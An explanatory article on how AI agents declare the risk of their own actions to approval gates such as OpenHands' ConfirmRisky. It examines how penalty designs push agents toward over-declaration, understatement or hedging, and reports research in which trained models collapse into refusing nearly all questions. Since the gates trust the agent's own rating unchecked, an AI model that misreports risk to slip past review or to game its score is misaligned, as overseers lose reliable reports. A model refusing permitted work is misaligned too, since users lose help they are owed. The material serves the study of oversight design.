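# Self-declared risk in AI agents: incentives under asymmetric penalties

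## How AI agents declare the risk of their own actions

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools such as a command line, a browser or a payment system. Some of its actions are hard to undo, and nobody can watch every step of an agent that takes hundreds of them. One response is to make the agent state how risky each action is before taking it, either as a probability or as a level such as LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH. Software then uses this statement, called a *declaration*, to decide whether the action runs at once or waits for a person to review it. The declaration's reliability depends partly on what the agent gains or loses by each answer.

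### One command in OpenHands

OpenHands, an open-source agent for software work, runs shell commands by calling a tool, and each call takes the form of a structured record. OpenHands' *Security* documentation page gives an example of a call that deletes a cache directory. The record contains the tool's name, the command `rm -rf /tmp/cache` (delete this directory and everything in it, without asking for confirmation) and a `security_risk` field set to HIGH.

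OpenHands adds a required risk field to the schema of every tool that can do more than read. The schema lists the arguments that a call must have. The model writes the command and its risk level in the same output, and OpenHands copies the level into its record of the action. A component called `LLMSecurityAnalyzer` then reads the level from that record for the rule that determines whether the action needs confirmation.

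Despite its name, this component analyses nothing. According to the OpenHands reference for programmers, it looks for a level that the model has set and returns it, or returns UNKNOWN if there is none. The developers count this as a saving, since it needs no second call to a model. (One line of their user guide, OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation*, credits the component with a separate model. The reference and the architecture page both have it reading the agent's own field, and Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, likewise describe an agent that rates itself.)

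The rule at the end of the chain is `ConfirmRisky`. On its default settings it treats the four levels as follows.

| Level | Kind of action | Examples | Default treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOW | Read-only | Reading a file, searching | Runs |
| MEDIUM | Modifies user data | Editing or creating files, API calls | Runs |
| HIGH | Dangerous operations | Deleting files, system commands | Waits for the user |
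| UNKNOWN | Not analysed, or indeterminate | Complex or ambiguous commands | Waits for the user |

A developer can lower the threshold to MEDIUM or LOW, or let actions rated UNKNOWN through. The developer has to turn on both the analyzer and the rule, because the analyzer alone does not change when the user has to confirm.

A *gate* is a rule that uses the agent's declaration of risk to let an action proceed, hold it for review or block it. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a state in which the agent pauses before an action, such as a deletion, until the user approves or rejects it. After a rejection, the agent may try something safer.

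In one of the user guide's sample programs, the user asks the agent to print "hello world" and, in capitals, to mark this as a high-risk action. If the agent complies, the program stops and prompts for confirmation, even though the command is harmless. The sample shows that the confirmation gate uses the agent's declared risk level without checking it. The developers wrote the sample to demonstrate the confirmation prompt, so it is not evidence of what agents do without such an instruction.

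After an agent labels an action HIGH, OpenHands keeps the label in the event history as part of an audit trail. The documentation describes no step in which anyone compares the label with what followed, and no reward or penalty that depends on it. A user who rejects an action can send back a reason, but the guide's sample reason is about the action, which seemed too risky, rather than the label. Wang and colleagues don't test the labels either. Their evaluation covers production failures, the overhead of the event log, continuous testing and benchmark performance. OpenHands lets an agent declare a risk level and can hold the action for approval, but anyone who wants to grade the agent's declarations has to supply the grading scheme.

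### Two designs that ask for confidence

Other designers ask the agent how confident it is. Higher confidence means lower declared risk, so an agent that overstates its confidence declares too little risk.

Sato (2026), in *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, proposes a record that an agent would submit with every action. The record would state the agent's goal, its reasons and its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the action is appropriate. A supervising component would write the record to a tamper-evident log before the action runs. The proposal is an individual draft, not a standard, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The June 2026 version expires on 10 December 2026.

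In one of Sato's example policies, an agent may close a booking on its own only if it states a confidence of at least 0.8. The agent can also ask for a human by entering REQUIRED in a separate field, and the action then waits even if the policy would have allowed it. Sato specifies that the supervising component does not verify the stated confidence, and advises implementers to treat it as "a declaration, not a guarantee".

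After each action, the component compares the action the agent announced with the action it took, character by character, and any mismatch suspends the session until a human has looked at it. This check ignores the agent's stated confidence. The closing log entry repeats the confidence number beside an outcome, but the outcome shows only whether the policy permitted the action, the policy denied it, or a human decision is pending. An auditor who read only that entry would not learn whether harm followed. Sato mentions miscalibrated confidence as a pattern that the log could expose, but attaches no penalty to it. Two rules constrain the number, but they catch only confidence that is too high. An agent that reports degraded input must stay below 0.6, and an agent that acts on a prediction is flagged if it claims 0.9 or more.

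*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, by three engineers at Amazon Web Services, describes a design in which an agent's statement about risk has consequences for the agent. The agent earns permissions through its record. Its last 50 actions determine a trust score from 0 to 100, with weights for accuracy (25%), safety, consistency and compliance (20% each) and efficiency (15%). With a score of up to 40, the agent may only read and list. From 41 it may also write, but a human must approve high-risk actions. Above 90 it has full access, and its actions are audited only afterward.

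One of the system's signals is a comparison of the agent's stated confidence with its past accuracy. The system penalizes overconfident failures at twice the normal rate. AWS states no penalty for underconfidence, although the comparison could in principle detect it too. If a failure after a modest statement of confidence is penalized at the normal rate, as the wording suggests, an agent can halve the penalty for failing by claiming less confidence beforehand.

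Other parts of the score might still penalize an agent that always states low confidence. Needless retries and wasted resources lower its efficiency score, and the rate at which operators reject its proposals caps its safety score, so a 30 percent rejection rate limits that score to 70. But AWS ties neither of these to stated confidence. The engineers present the system as an architectural pattern and report no measurements of how agents respond to it.

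### Three things "risk" can mean

The word "risk" in a declaration can mean the probability of harm, its severity, or their product, the expected harm. These measures can rank the same actions differently. Suppose clearing a cache has a 10% chance of wasting an hour of someone's time, and altering a production database has a 0.1% chance of wasting a thousand hours. Clearing the cache is a hundred times riskier by probability, but the database change is a thousand times riskier by severity and ten times riskier by expected harm (one hour against six minutes).

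People who grade agents often combine the likelihood of harm with its severity. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) instructs its safety evaluator to consider both. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) includes a rubric that runs from 3 for certainly no risk down to 0 for a likely severe risk. A likely mild risk and a possible severe risk both score 1, so a reader who sees only the score can't tell which one it refers to.

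The OpenHands architecture page assigns risk levels by kind of action. Deleting a file is HIGH whether the file is a scratch copy or the only copy, so an agent that marks `rm -rf /tmp/cache` as HIGH is applying the definitions correctly, even if the chance of harm is tiny. Developers can also replace these definitions. A sample policy in the OpenHands guide tells the agent to raise the risk to HIGH for any action that sends data externally, so an agent that does this for a harmless upload is following its instructions.

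To judge whether a declaration is too high, an observer must first know what it measures. If it states a probability, the observer can check it by counting how often harm followed. The *true risk* of an action is the probability of harm given what the agent knows when it declares. *Over-declaration* is stating more risk than that, and *under-declaration* is stating less. An agent has good *calibration* if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, about one in ten of the actions to which it gives a 10% chance of harm does harm.

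### Declarations and outside ratings

A self-declared risk rating comes from the agent that proposes the action. Many products get the rating from something else, which changes the incentives. Barbaste and colleagues examined eleven coding agents and describe self-rating in only one, OpenHands. OpenAI's Codex sends the planned action to a separate language model session, which checks it against a written policy. If that reviewer times out or returns garbled output, the action is blocked. Anthropic's Claude Code also has a classifier, placed between its fixed rules and the prompt to the user. Mistral Vibe and OpenCode have no risk classifier and rely on rules and permissions. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research tool of about a hundred lines, has little more than limits on steps, cost and time.

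OpenHands can combine the agent's declared risk level with ratings from other analyzers. Its developers warn that attackers can manipulate the model and disguise dangerous commands from it, and they offer analyzers that match commands against fixed patterns. When several analyzers run together, OpenHands uses the highest level. If the patterns yield HIGH and the agent declares LOW, the action counts as HIGH. The pattern analyzers can therefore correct an under-declaration but not an over-declaration, because an agent's HIGH stands even when every pattern yields LOW.

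AWS's security guidance page *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings* advises against relying on an agent's own confidence at an approval gate. The reasoning is that an agent would not have proposed an action it thought was wrong, so reviewers should look to independent signals such as anomaly detection and policy checks. This reasoning applies less well to declared risk than to confidence that an action is right, since an agent may consider a deletion the right next step and still put the chance of harm at 5%.

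### The argument against one-sided penalties

A yes-or-no declaration (high or low) and a yes-or-no outcome (harm or no harm) can meet in four ways.

| | Harm follows | No harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| High declaration | Correct warning | *False alarm* |
| Low declaration | *Miss* | Correct all-clear |

A *one-sided penalty* punishes only misses, while a *lopsided penalty* punishes both misses and false alarms, but misses more heavily. There are objections to the one-sided kind, but its appeal to designers is understandable, because a miss may mean a lost database, while a false alarm may take only a few seconds of someone's attention.

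1. The scorer punishes misses.
2. False alarms are free.
3. The agent does whatever maximises its score.
4. The agent has no other stake in what it declares.

Therefore the agent gives the highest declaration for every action, whatever the true risk. This is *blanket over-declaration*.

5. The reader cannot undo the inflation.

Therefore the signal is lost, and the declaration tells the reader nothing about which actions are dangerous.

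The first four premises give the agent a reason to declare HIGH even when the risk is tiny. Suppose an agent loses 100 points for a miss, and an action has a true risk of one in a thousand. Declaring LOW then loses the agent 0.1 points on average, while declaring HIGH loses it nothing. A lower true risk shrinks this difference but never reverses it, so the agent declares even a directory listing HIGH if it sees any chance of harm in it. The signal is then lost through *pooling*, in which the agent gives the same declaration to actions of different true risk, so the reader cannot tell them apart.

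The scoring rule determines whether premises 1 and 2 hold, and a designer could choose a different one, such as a proper scoring rule, under which an agent gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. Premise 3 is an empirical claim about what training does to language models. Premise 4 concerns any consequences a declaration might have for the agent apart from its score, such as a wait at the gate or a refusal. Premise 5 concerns what a reader who knows how the agent is scored can still infer from its declarations, and whether a reviewer who has approved a long run of harmless actions declared HIGH still reads the next declaration. The following sections test the premises in order, starting with the scoring rule and which declarations it encourages.

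## The report that pays best under a lopsided penalty

A designer who punishes misses more heavily than false alarms should expect some over-declaration. How much depends on the two penalties and on whether the agent has to state a flag, a probability or an amount of harm. If the agent cares only about its expected score (the average penalty it foresees given its beliefs), it may do better by reporting something other than what it believes. Forecasters call this *hedging*, and *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) defines it this way for probability forecasts.

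### A flag

Let *p* be the true risk of an action, *m* the cost of a miss and *f* the cost of a false alarm. If the agent declares LOW, it pays *m* with probability *p*, or *pm* on average. If it declares HIGH, it pays *f* with probability 1 − *p*, or (1 − *p*)*f* on average. HIGH is the cheaper answer when *pm* is larger than (1 − *p*)*f*, which rearranges to

*p* > *f* / (*f* + *m*).

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold for any yes-or-no decision whose two errors have different costs. In one of its cases, a college can offer academic support to a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so offering support has the lower expected cost once the chance of dropping out passes 9.1%.

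The threshold depends only on the ratio of the penalties, so doubling both doesn't change it. To compare different ratios, suppose an agent performs 1,000 actions: 900 directory listings with a true risk of 0.1% each, 80 file edits at 2% and 20 deletions at 30%. The penalty for a miss is 20.

| False-alarm cost *f* | Threshold | Actions declared HIGH | Share of those that do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
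| 1 | 4.8% | 20 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 100 | 7.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.05% | 1,000 | 0.85% |
| 0 | 0% | 1,000 | 0.85% |

With a miss penalty twenty times the false-alarm penalty, the agent still declares 98% of its actions LOW. It declares everything HIGH only when the threshold falls below the risk of its safest action, which here happens at a false-alarm penalty of about 0.02, a thousandth of the miss penalty. Blanket over-declaration therefore requires a false-alarm penalty at or near zero, and asymmetry alone isn't enough. How near to zero depends on the agent's work. An agent whose safest action carried a 5% risk would declare everything HIGH even at twenty to one.

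Reward that an agent loses by being too cautious works like a penalty for false alarms. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores a language model that may answer a question or refuse it. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points, and refusing a question that has an answer loses *C*. The model should answer when its chance of being right is at least (*L* − *C*)/(1 + *L*). For *L* = 20 and *C* = 10, that threshold is 48%. Cutting *C* to 2 raises it to 86%, and cutting *C* to zero raises it only to 95%, because a needless refusal still forgoes the point for a correct answer.

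A report of HIGH at 5% risk is accurate if the operator has defined HIGH as "above 4.8%". If the penalties of 20 and 1 match the operator's real losses, the operator would choose that threshold too.

### A stated probability

It might seem that asking for a number would give the reader finer information than a flag. With linear penalties it doesn't. Suppose the agent reports a probability *r*, pays *m*(1 − *r*) if harm follows and pays *fr* if none does. Its expected penalty is

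*pm*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*fr*.

The expected loss changes linearly with *r*, so it is lowest at one end of the scale, and the agent does best by reporting either 0 or 1. The expected loss is *pm* for reporting 0 and (1 − *p*)*f* for reporting 1, the same as for LOW and HIGH. With *m* = 20 and *f* = 1, an agent that believes the risk is 10% expects to lose 2 points by reporting 0, 1.89 by reporting the honest 10%, 1.45 by reporting 50% and 0.9 by reporting 100%, so it reports 100%. If it believes the risk is 2%, it expects to lose 0.4 points by reporting 0 and 0.98 by reporting 100%, so it reports 0.

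The best report also jumps from 0 to 1 when both errors carry the same penalty. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) shows that the plain distance between forecast and outcome is not a proper scoring rule, because it is linear. The best report under that score is 0 for any belief below 50% and 1 for any belief of 50% or more (Brehmer and Gneiting, *Properization*, 2018). A lopsided penalty only moves the jump, from 50% to 4.8% in the example.

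Squared penalties give a smoother answer. Let the agent pay *m*(1 − *r*)² after harm and *fr*² after none. The expected penalty is now a curve with its lowest point at

*r* = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

This is a special case of a theorem in Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009). If a designer multiplies a score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best report is the one that would be honest if each outcome's probability were multiplied by its weight. Here, the agent does best by multiplying its true odds of harm (the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm) by *m*/*f*. Some lopsided scores still give the honest report the best expected score, but squared error weighted by outcome does not.

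The table gives the best reports for the three kinds of action from the earlier example, again with *m* = 20.

| False-alarm cost *f* | Listing (true risk 0.1%) | Edit (2%) | Deletion (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 2% | 30% |
| 1 | 2% | 29% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 80% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 67% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Every report in the middle rows is too high, but the reported risk is still lower for the listing than for the edit, and lower for the edit than for the deletion. This order disappears only in the last row.

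### An amount of harm

An agent could also declare how much harm to expect, for instance in hours of repair work. Suppose the penalty is *m* for each hour by which the declaration falls short of the actual harm and *f* for each hour of excess. Raising the declaration by an hour reduces the penalty by *m* if the harm turns out larger and increases it by *f* if it doesn't. The agent should keep raising it until the chance of a larger harm has fallen to *f*/(*f* + *m*), the same threshold as for the flag. Statisticians call such a point a *quantile* and this penalty the *pinball loss*. With *m* = 20 and *f* = 1, the agent declares the 95.2% quantile, which the actual harm exceeds no more than about 5 times in 100. Gneiting gives the general result and the special case of equal penalties, in which the best report is the median.

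Suppose a deletion does no harm with probability 90%, but needs one hour of repair with probability 6%, ten hours with probability 3% and a hundred hours with probability 1%. The average harm is 1.36 hours. At *f* = 1 the agent should declare one hour, because the chance of greater harm is 4%, which is below the threshold of just under 4.8%. At *f* = 0.1 the threshold drops to 0.5%, and the best declaration rises to a hundred hours. At *f* = 0 any declaration of a hundred hours or more incurs no penalty, so the agent has no reason to prefer a hundred hours to a million.

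The one-hour answer is below the average harm, even though the penalty is twenty times as heavy for understating harm as for overstating it. Rare disasters make up most of the expected harm, and a quantile doesn't depend on how bad the cases beyond it are. A designer who wants the expected harm but scores the answer with a pinball loss may therefore encourage the understatement that the penalty was meant to prevent.

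Levels such as LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH can work in the same way if they stand for severity. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) describes scores for weather warnings that use one fixed threshold probability for every level. Under these scores, the forecaster issues the highest level whose chance of being reached meets the threshold. If MEDIUM meant more than one hour of repair and HIGH more than ten, the deletion would rate LOW with a threshold of 4.8% and HIGH with a threshold of 0.5%.

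A constant declaration can outscore an informed one, even when the score penalises both overestimates and underestimates, if the designer asks for one quantity but uses a score suited to another. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared an informed forecaster, who always gave the true mean, with one who said 5 every day and one who said 0.05 every day. Under absolute error, the constant 0.05 beat the informed forecaster (0.96 against 0.97, where lower is better). Under relative error, which divides the miss by the forecast, the constant 5 beat the informed forecaster (0.87 against 0.97). A fourth forecaster, who had the same information as the informed one but tailored each report to the score, did best on both measures (0.86 and 0.75).

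### Bias in economic forecasts

Economists face the reverse problem when they read forecasts without knowing the forecasters' incentives. In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) studied predictions of US output growth by 108 professionals, each with at least 20 quarters of forecasts. Ninety of them predicted too little growth on average. Earlier research had often taken such bias as a sign of irrationality because it assumed that forecasters minimise squared error, which penalises overprediction and underprediction equally.

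Elliott and colleagues let the two directions of error have different weights, as in the squared penalties above, and estimated the weights from the forecasts. With equal weights, they rejected rationality for close to 30% of the forecasters at the 5% significance level. With free weights, the rate fell to about 5%, which is what chance alone would produce if all the forecasters were rational. Typical forecasters behaved as if predicting too much growth were up to about twice as bad as predicting too little, far below the ratios that lead to blanket over-declaration.

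This does not establish that the forecasters were rational. Elliott and colleagues point out that their test has little power on samples this small, so it could miss real inefficiency. Likewise, an auditor who finds that harm occurs less often than an AI agent declares cannot tell from the gap alone whether the agent misjudges risk or is responding sensibly to its penalties.

In the same work, Elliott and colleagues also examined a different survey that lists affiliations, and found that six academic forecasters had weights closer to equal than 12 from industry and 15 from banking. This hints at a role for incentives, since academics presumably have less to lose from an error in one particular direction, but Elliott and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive with so few people.

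### Shifted reports and pooled reports

A *shifted report* differs from the true risk but rises whenever the true risk rises. A reader who knows the penalties can correct it by running the agent's calculation backward. Under the squared penalties with *m* = 20 and *f* = 1, an agent that believes the risk is 10% reports 69%. The reader converts 69% to odds of about 2.2 to 1, divides by 20 to get odds of about 0.11 to 1, and converts those back to 10%. Brehmer and Gneiting describe a family of scores that raise the error to some power, and for every power above 1, each belief leads to a different report. If the error is cubed, a forecaster who believes the risk is 10% reports 25%, and the reader can convert that back to 10%.

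Pooling, or giving different risks the same report, removes the information that such a correction needs. Every flag does this to some extent. At a threshold of 4.8%, a HIGH means only that the risk exceeds 4.8%, so it could be 5% or 95%. Blanket over-declaration pools every risk. If an agent declares 100% for both a listing and a deletion, the reader has to look at the commands to tell which is riskier.

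A coarse scale can turn shifted reports into pooled ones, where actions with different risks get the same label. At a false-alarm penalty of 0.01, the best reports in the table above were 67%, 98% and 99.9%. A reader who sees these numbers can still recover the true risks. But if the software converts anything above 60% into HIGH, all three actions get that label, even though the false-alarm penalty is above zero.

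The backward calculation also assumes that the reader knows the penalties and that the agent is maximising its score under them. If either assumption fails, the reader has to check the agent's declarations against what happened. An experiment by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, shows what that check requires. They trained a small language model to read a description of a simulated robot pushing a cube past a protected object and to give the probability of each possible outcome, including hazards. The model was accurate. They then trained it further on pairs of candidate outcomes, with a simulated judge picking the one closer to what had happened. The Bradley-Terry training objective, which is common in preference learning, raised the probability of the chosen outcome relative to the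 other.

This inflated the hazard probabilities, in one case to 36.7% where the truth was 20%. The training objective caused the inflation, not a lopsided penalty, but anyone reading the probabilities faces the same problem. Shi and colleagues had chosen a cut-off of 23% for the original model, above which the robot would not push. With the retrained model, that cut-off wrongly stopped the robot in about 13% of situations, up from 1.7%. Raising it to between 42% and 46% recovered the lost value, so the model still ranked situations by risk well enough for a gate. The ranking was a little worse, though, when the model had to choose among several pushes in the same layout, compared with a model trained on the same comparisons with a better objective. To find the new cut-off, Shi and colleagues needed the true frequencies of harm, which are hard to get in the cases where people use comparisons.

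### Where language models put the threshold

All of this describes an ideal agent. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured the threshold at which eight language models stop acting on their own judgement and hand the decision to a person. The models were two each from the Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families.

The tasks came from records of human decisions. A model had to predict whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers had judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, or which of two films a viewer preferred. A fifth set, of ethical dilemmas about self-driving cars, served as a robustness check. The model usually received a hint from a simple statistical model, including its accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The model made its prediction, then saw it again and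 chose whether to implement it or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju sampled 250 cases per condition, or 50 where the model reasoned at length.

Their best rule differs slightly from *f*/(*f* + *m*), because every escalation takes a person's time, even one that catches a mistake. Let *c* be the penalty for a review and *m* the penalty for an uncaught error. Implementing has an expected penalty of *m* times the chance of error, and escalating always has a penalty of *c*, so the model should escalate when the chance of error exceeds *c*/*m*. (The flag formula gives the same answer if *m* is replaced by *m* − *c*, the net saving from a correct escalation.) If the penalty for an error is four times that for a review, the model should escalate when it is less than 75% sure of being right. The threshold would be 80% if reviews were penalized only when needless. At twenty to one, the two thresholds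 are nearly equal, at 95% and 95.2%.

Review can be expensive relative to the errors it prevents. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026), which presents an escalation system for content moderation, assigns a cost to every review. It puts this cost at about 0.64 times that of an undetected error, based on reviewers' wages and the business lost when errors drive customers away.

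DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated each model's threshold as the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for the larger Qwen model, 85% for Mistral Small 24B, 91% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the fitted line put the threshold above 100%, so by this estimate they would escalate more than half the time even at 100% accuracy.

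No prompt in this part of the experiment stated any costs, so these thresholds are better read as the models' default attitudes. They differ by between 6 and more than 25 points from the 75% that suits a cost ratio of four. By the formula, GPT-5-mini acted as if an error cost about twice as much as a review, and Llama 4 Maverick as if it cost about twelve times as much. All eight models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, so even the most cautious took it into account.

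The models' estimates of their own accuracy were a separate source of error. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred these estimates from how often each model escalated without the hint. The models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. Mixtral 8x7B was overconfident but still quick to escalate, so a high escalation rate does not show that a model overestimates its risk.

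DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether they could move two models' thresholds by telling them that a wrong answer carries four times the penalty of escalating, letting them reason longer, or doing both. The table shows how often each model's choice matched the 75% rule.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost ratio stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
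| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Their introduction says that stating the costs alone "has no effect", which fits Qwen but not GPT-5-mini, whose score rose by 11 points. (GPT-5-mini cannot switch its reasoning off entirely, which may explain the difference.)

Fine-tuning worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, multiplying the chance of error by the cost ratio and comparing the result with the cost of a review. Afterward, the model chose correctly at least 98% of the time at ratios from 2 to 50, and it made no mistakes on the held-out film task. Without the hint, its score on the two tasks they retested fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% at a ratio of four, because it made up an accuracy and calculated from that. The model had learned to apply a threshold to a risk it was given, but an agent that declares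 its own risk also has to estimate that risk.

Other experiments also find that telling a model about a penalty has little effect on its behavior. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 and found almost no change in the models' confidence or in how often they declined to answer. Greater ability doesn't reliably help either. Among the 20 models that Lei and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and GPT-5 only 61%, yet GPT-5 scored slightly higher when errors were weighted by their consequences, because it more often refused questions that had no proper answer.

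Yamin and colleagues asked six small models for a probability and a decision, without any reasoning. Between a quarter and a half of the models' decisions contradicted their own stated probabilities. When the models were given the same evidence plus the penalty for each error, their stated probabilities also shifted by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain. Correcting a shifted report by working backward from the penalties assumes that the penalties changed only the report and not the belief. In these models, stating the penalties changed the probability itself, which the correction formula doesn't account for.

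## What language models learn when only one kind of error is punished

If only misses carry a penalty, an agent that maximises its expected score declares every action HIGH. Experiments are needed to show whether a language model learns this strategy, because it learns from the responses it tries rather than by working out the best one in advance. Training makes a response more likely when it scored better than the alternatives the model tried, and the model also brings habits from its earlier training.

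No published experiment seems to have trained an agent to declare the risk of its own actions while penalising missed risks but not false alarms. The closest evidence comes from models that learned to estimate quantities, abstain from answering questions or report on their own conduct.

### Estimates and warnings

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) uses a training reward with nearly one-sided penalties. A language model interviews simulated patients and loses 1.5 points for understating a case's severity and 2 points for missing a warning sign. None of the reward's eight penalties is specifically for overstating severity. The reward may still punish some overstatement, because the model also loses 2 points for a hallucination, which could cover an invented symptom.

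*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) examines training with a faulty grader. In one experiment, the grader accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the truth in either direction. In another, it accepted wrong answers in only one direction, so an overestimate could receive full reward while an equally large underestimate received none, or the reverse. The one-sided grader accepted fewer wrong answers than the two-sided one at the start of training, but nearly all of them by the end, and the models did worse than under the two-sided grader. The paper infers that one-sided tolerance pushes a model toward systematic overestimation or underestimation. Leaving false alarms unpunished is an extreme case of this tolerance, because it sets no limit on how far a model can overstate risk.

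Learners that face penalties for both errors stop well short of flagging everything. *SA-DRL* (2026) trained a ransomware detector, which is not a language model, with a penalty of 2 for a miss and 0.5 for a false alarm. Compared with a reward without this asymmetry, the miss rate fell by 43% and the false alarm rate rose by only 0.20 percentage points. *CRS-Triage* (2026) studied a system that sorts patients by urgency. As the penalty for understating urgency increased, the system understated it less and overstated it more. The paper settles on a penalty ratio of three to one.

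### A reward for answering or abstaining

Researchers have studied asymmetric penalties in language models most closely in question answering. A common reward gives the model 1 point for a correct answer, takes away λ points for a wrong one and gives 0 for "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is *q*, answering earns *q* − λ(1 − *q*) on average. Answering therefore beats abstaining when

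*q* > λ / (1 + λ).

The threshold is 50% when λ = 1, 82% when λ = 4.5, and 90% when λ = 9. It comes from the UtilityBench formula in the previous section, without the penalty for a needless refusal.

Abstaining resembles a HIGH declaration in that it never loses points, but it also forgoes the point for a correct answer.

### How training can lead to total abstention

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that a trained model can do something quite different from a score maximiser. Under this reward, it can drift toward abstaining on every question, including those it would almost certainly get right. In the class of models they analyse, this collapse needs three conditions:

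- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The decision to answer runs through a few parameters that all questions share, which limits how differently the model can treat them.
- The model abstains during training, as an action it takes instead of answering.

Removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse. For example, a model with a separate adjustable number for each question would learn the λ/(1 + λ) rule almost exactly.

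To see how the collapse starts, suppose that 80% of the questions are hard and the model gets 25% of them right, while the other 20% are easy and it gets 95% right. At λ = 4.5, answering a hard question loses 3.1 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.7. Since there are also four times as many hard questions, they push the shared parameters toward abstaining about 17 times as strongly as the easy ones push them toward answering. The model therefore becomes less likely to answer easy questions too.

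Developers usually include an anchor in such training. This is a penalty for departing from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution lies from another. One might expect the anchor to pull the model back toward answering. Let *P* be the model's chance of answering a question, *v* the internal score that determines *P*, *v*₀ the original value of that score, *g* the average gain from answering and β the weight of the anchor. In the simplest case, the training push on *v* is

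*P*(1 − *P*) × [*g* − β(*v* − *v*₀)].

The first term in the brackets comes from the reward and the second from the anchor. The factor in front multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. Once the model almost always abstains, both the reward and the anchor have almost no effect on it.

The anchor also penalizes total abstention only lightly. If a model originally answered 88% of questions, abstaining on all of them gives a KL divergence of about 2.1. At typical anchor weights of 0.001 to 0.05, the penalty is at most about 0.11 points per question. In an example that Che and colleagues calibrated to public benchmark results, total abstention beats the original model at any anchor weight below 0.116. Measuring the KL divergence in the opposite direction would keep the model answering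 some questions, because the divergence would then grow without limit as *P*, the probability of answering, approaches zero, but developers don't normally use this version.

A developer could easily overlook the collapse. The average reward starts negative and climbs toward zero as the model stops answering, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

### The collapse in two language models

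Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, using short factual questions. The model got 80% of the questions right only 15% to 35% of the time, and the other 20% right at least 90% of the time. Its first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read off the exact probability that it would answer.

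Che and colleagues tracked 500 easy questions that they had kept out of training. In all three runs of the smaller model, the median chance of answering fell from 100% to less than 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to respond, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

| Median chance of answering an easy question | 1.5B model, three runs | 7B model, one run |
|---|---|---|
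| Before training | 100% | 55% |
| Lowest stage | at most 0.002% | about 0.01% |
| End of training | at most 0.002% | 100% |
| Control run, after ten steps | 100% | 93% |

The control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left everything else unchanged, including the anchor. The model kept answering easy questions, so the losses on hard questions must have caused the collapse. At the end of the collapsed runs, the push from the reward was exactly zero, and the push from the anchor was less than a billionth.

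The larger model spent about 6,000 steps on this plateau before it began answering again. The theory predicts such an escape, but only after a very long time. The median chance of answering returned to 100%, but the average recovered only to 65%, so the model still refused many easy questions.

Other training runs with the same kind of reward have not produced models that refuse everything. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two models of about 8 billion parameters with λ = 1, and both still answered some questions. Che and colleagues point out that the threshold is only 50% at λ = 1, and that well-chosen training questions can make answering earn more reward on average than refusing, in which case the first condition fails. That condition may still often hold on hard material. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that also uses λ = 1, only three of more than 36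 leading models scored above zero when it launched in 2025.

One of Pan and colleagues' comparison methods was closer to one-sided training. They trained a Llama model on pairs of responses in which "I don't know" counted as better than a wrong answer. On one dataset the model's accuracy fell to 69.6%, against more than 87% for the other methods, because it abstained too often.

### Training a confidence report instead

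Che and colleagues' remedy is to stop the model from abstaining during training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence, which is scored with a proper scoring rule. A threshold turns low-confidence answers into abstentions only after training. Every question therefore yields information about whether the model was right, and the confidence report has no point at which the reward and the anchor both vanish.

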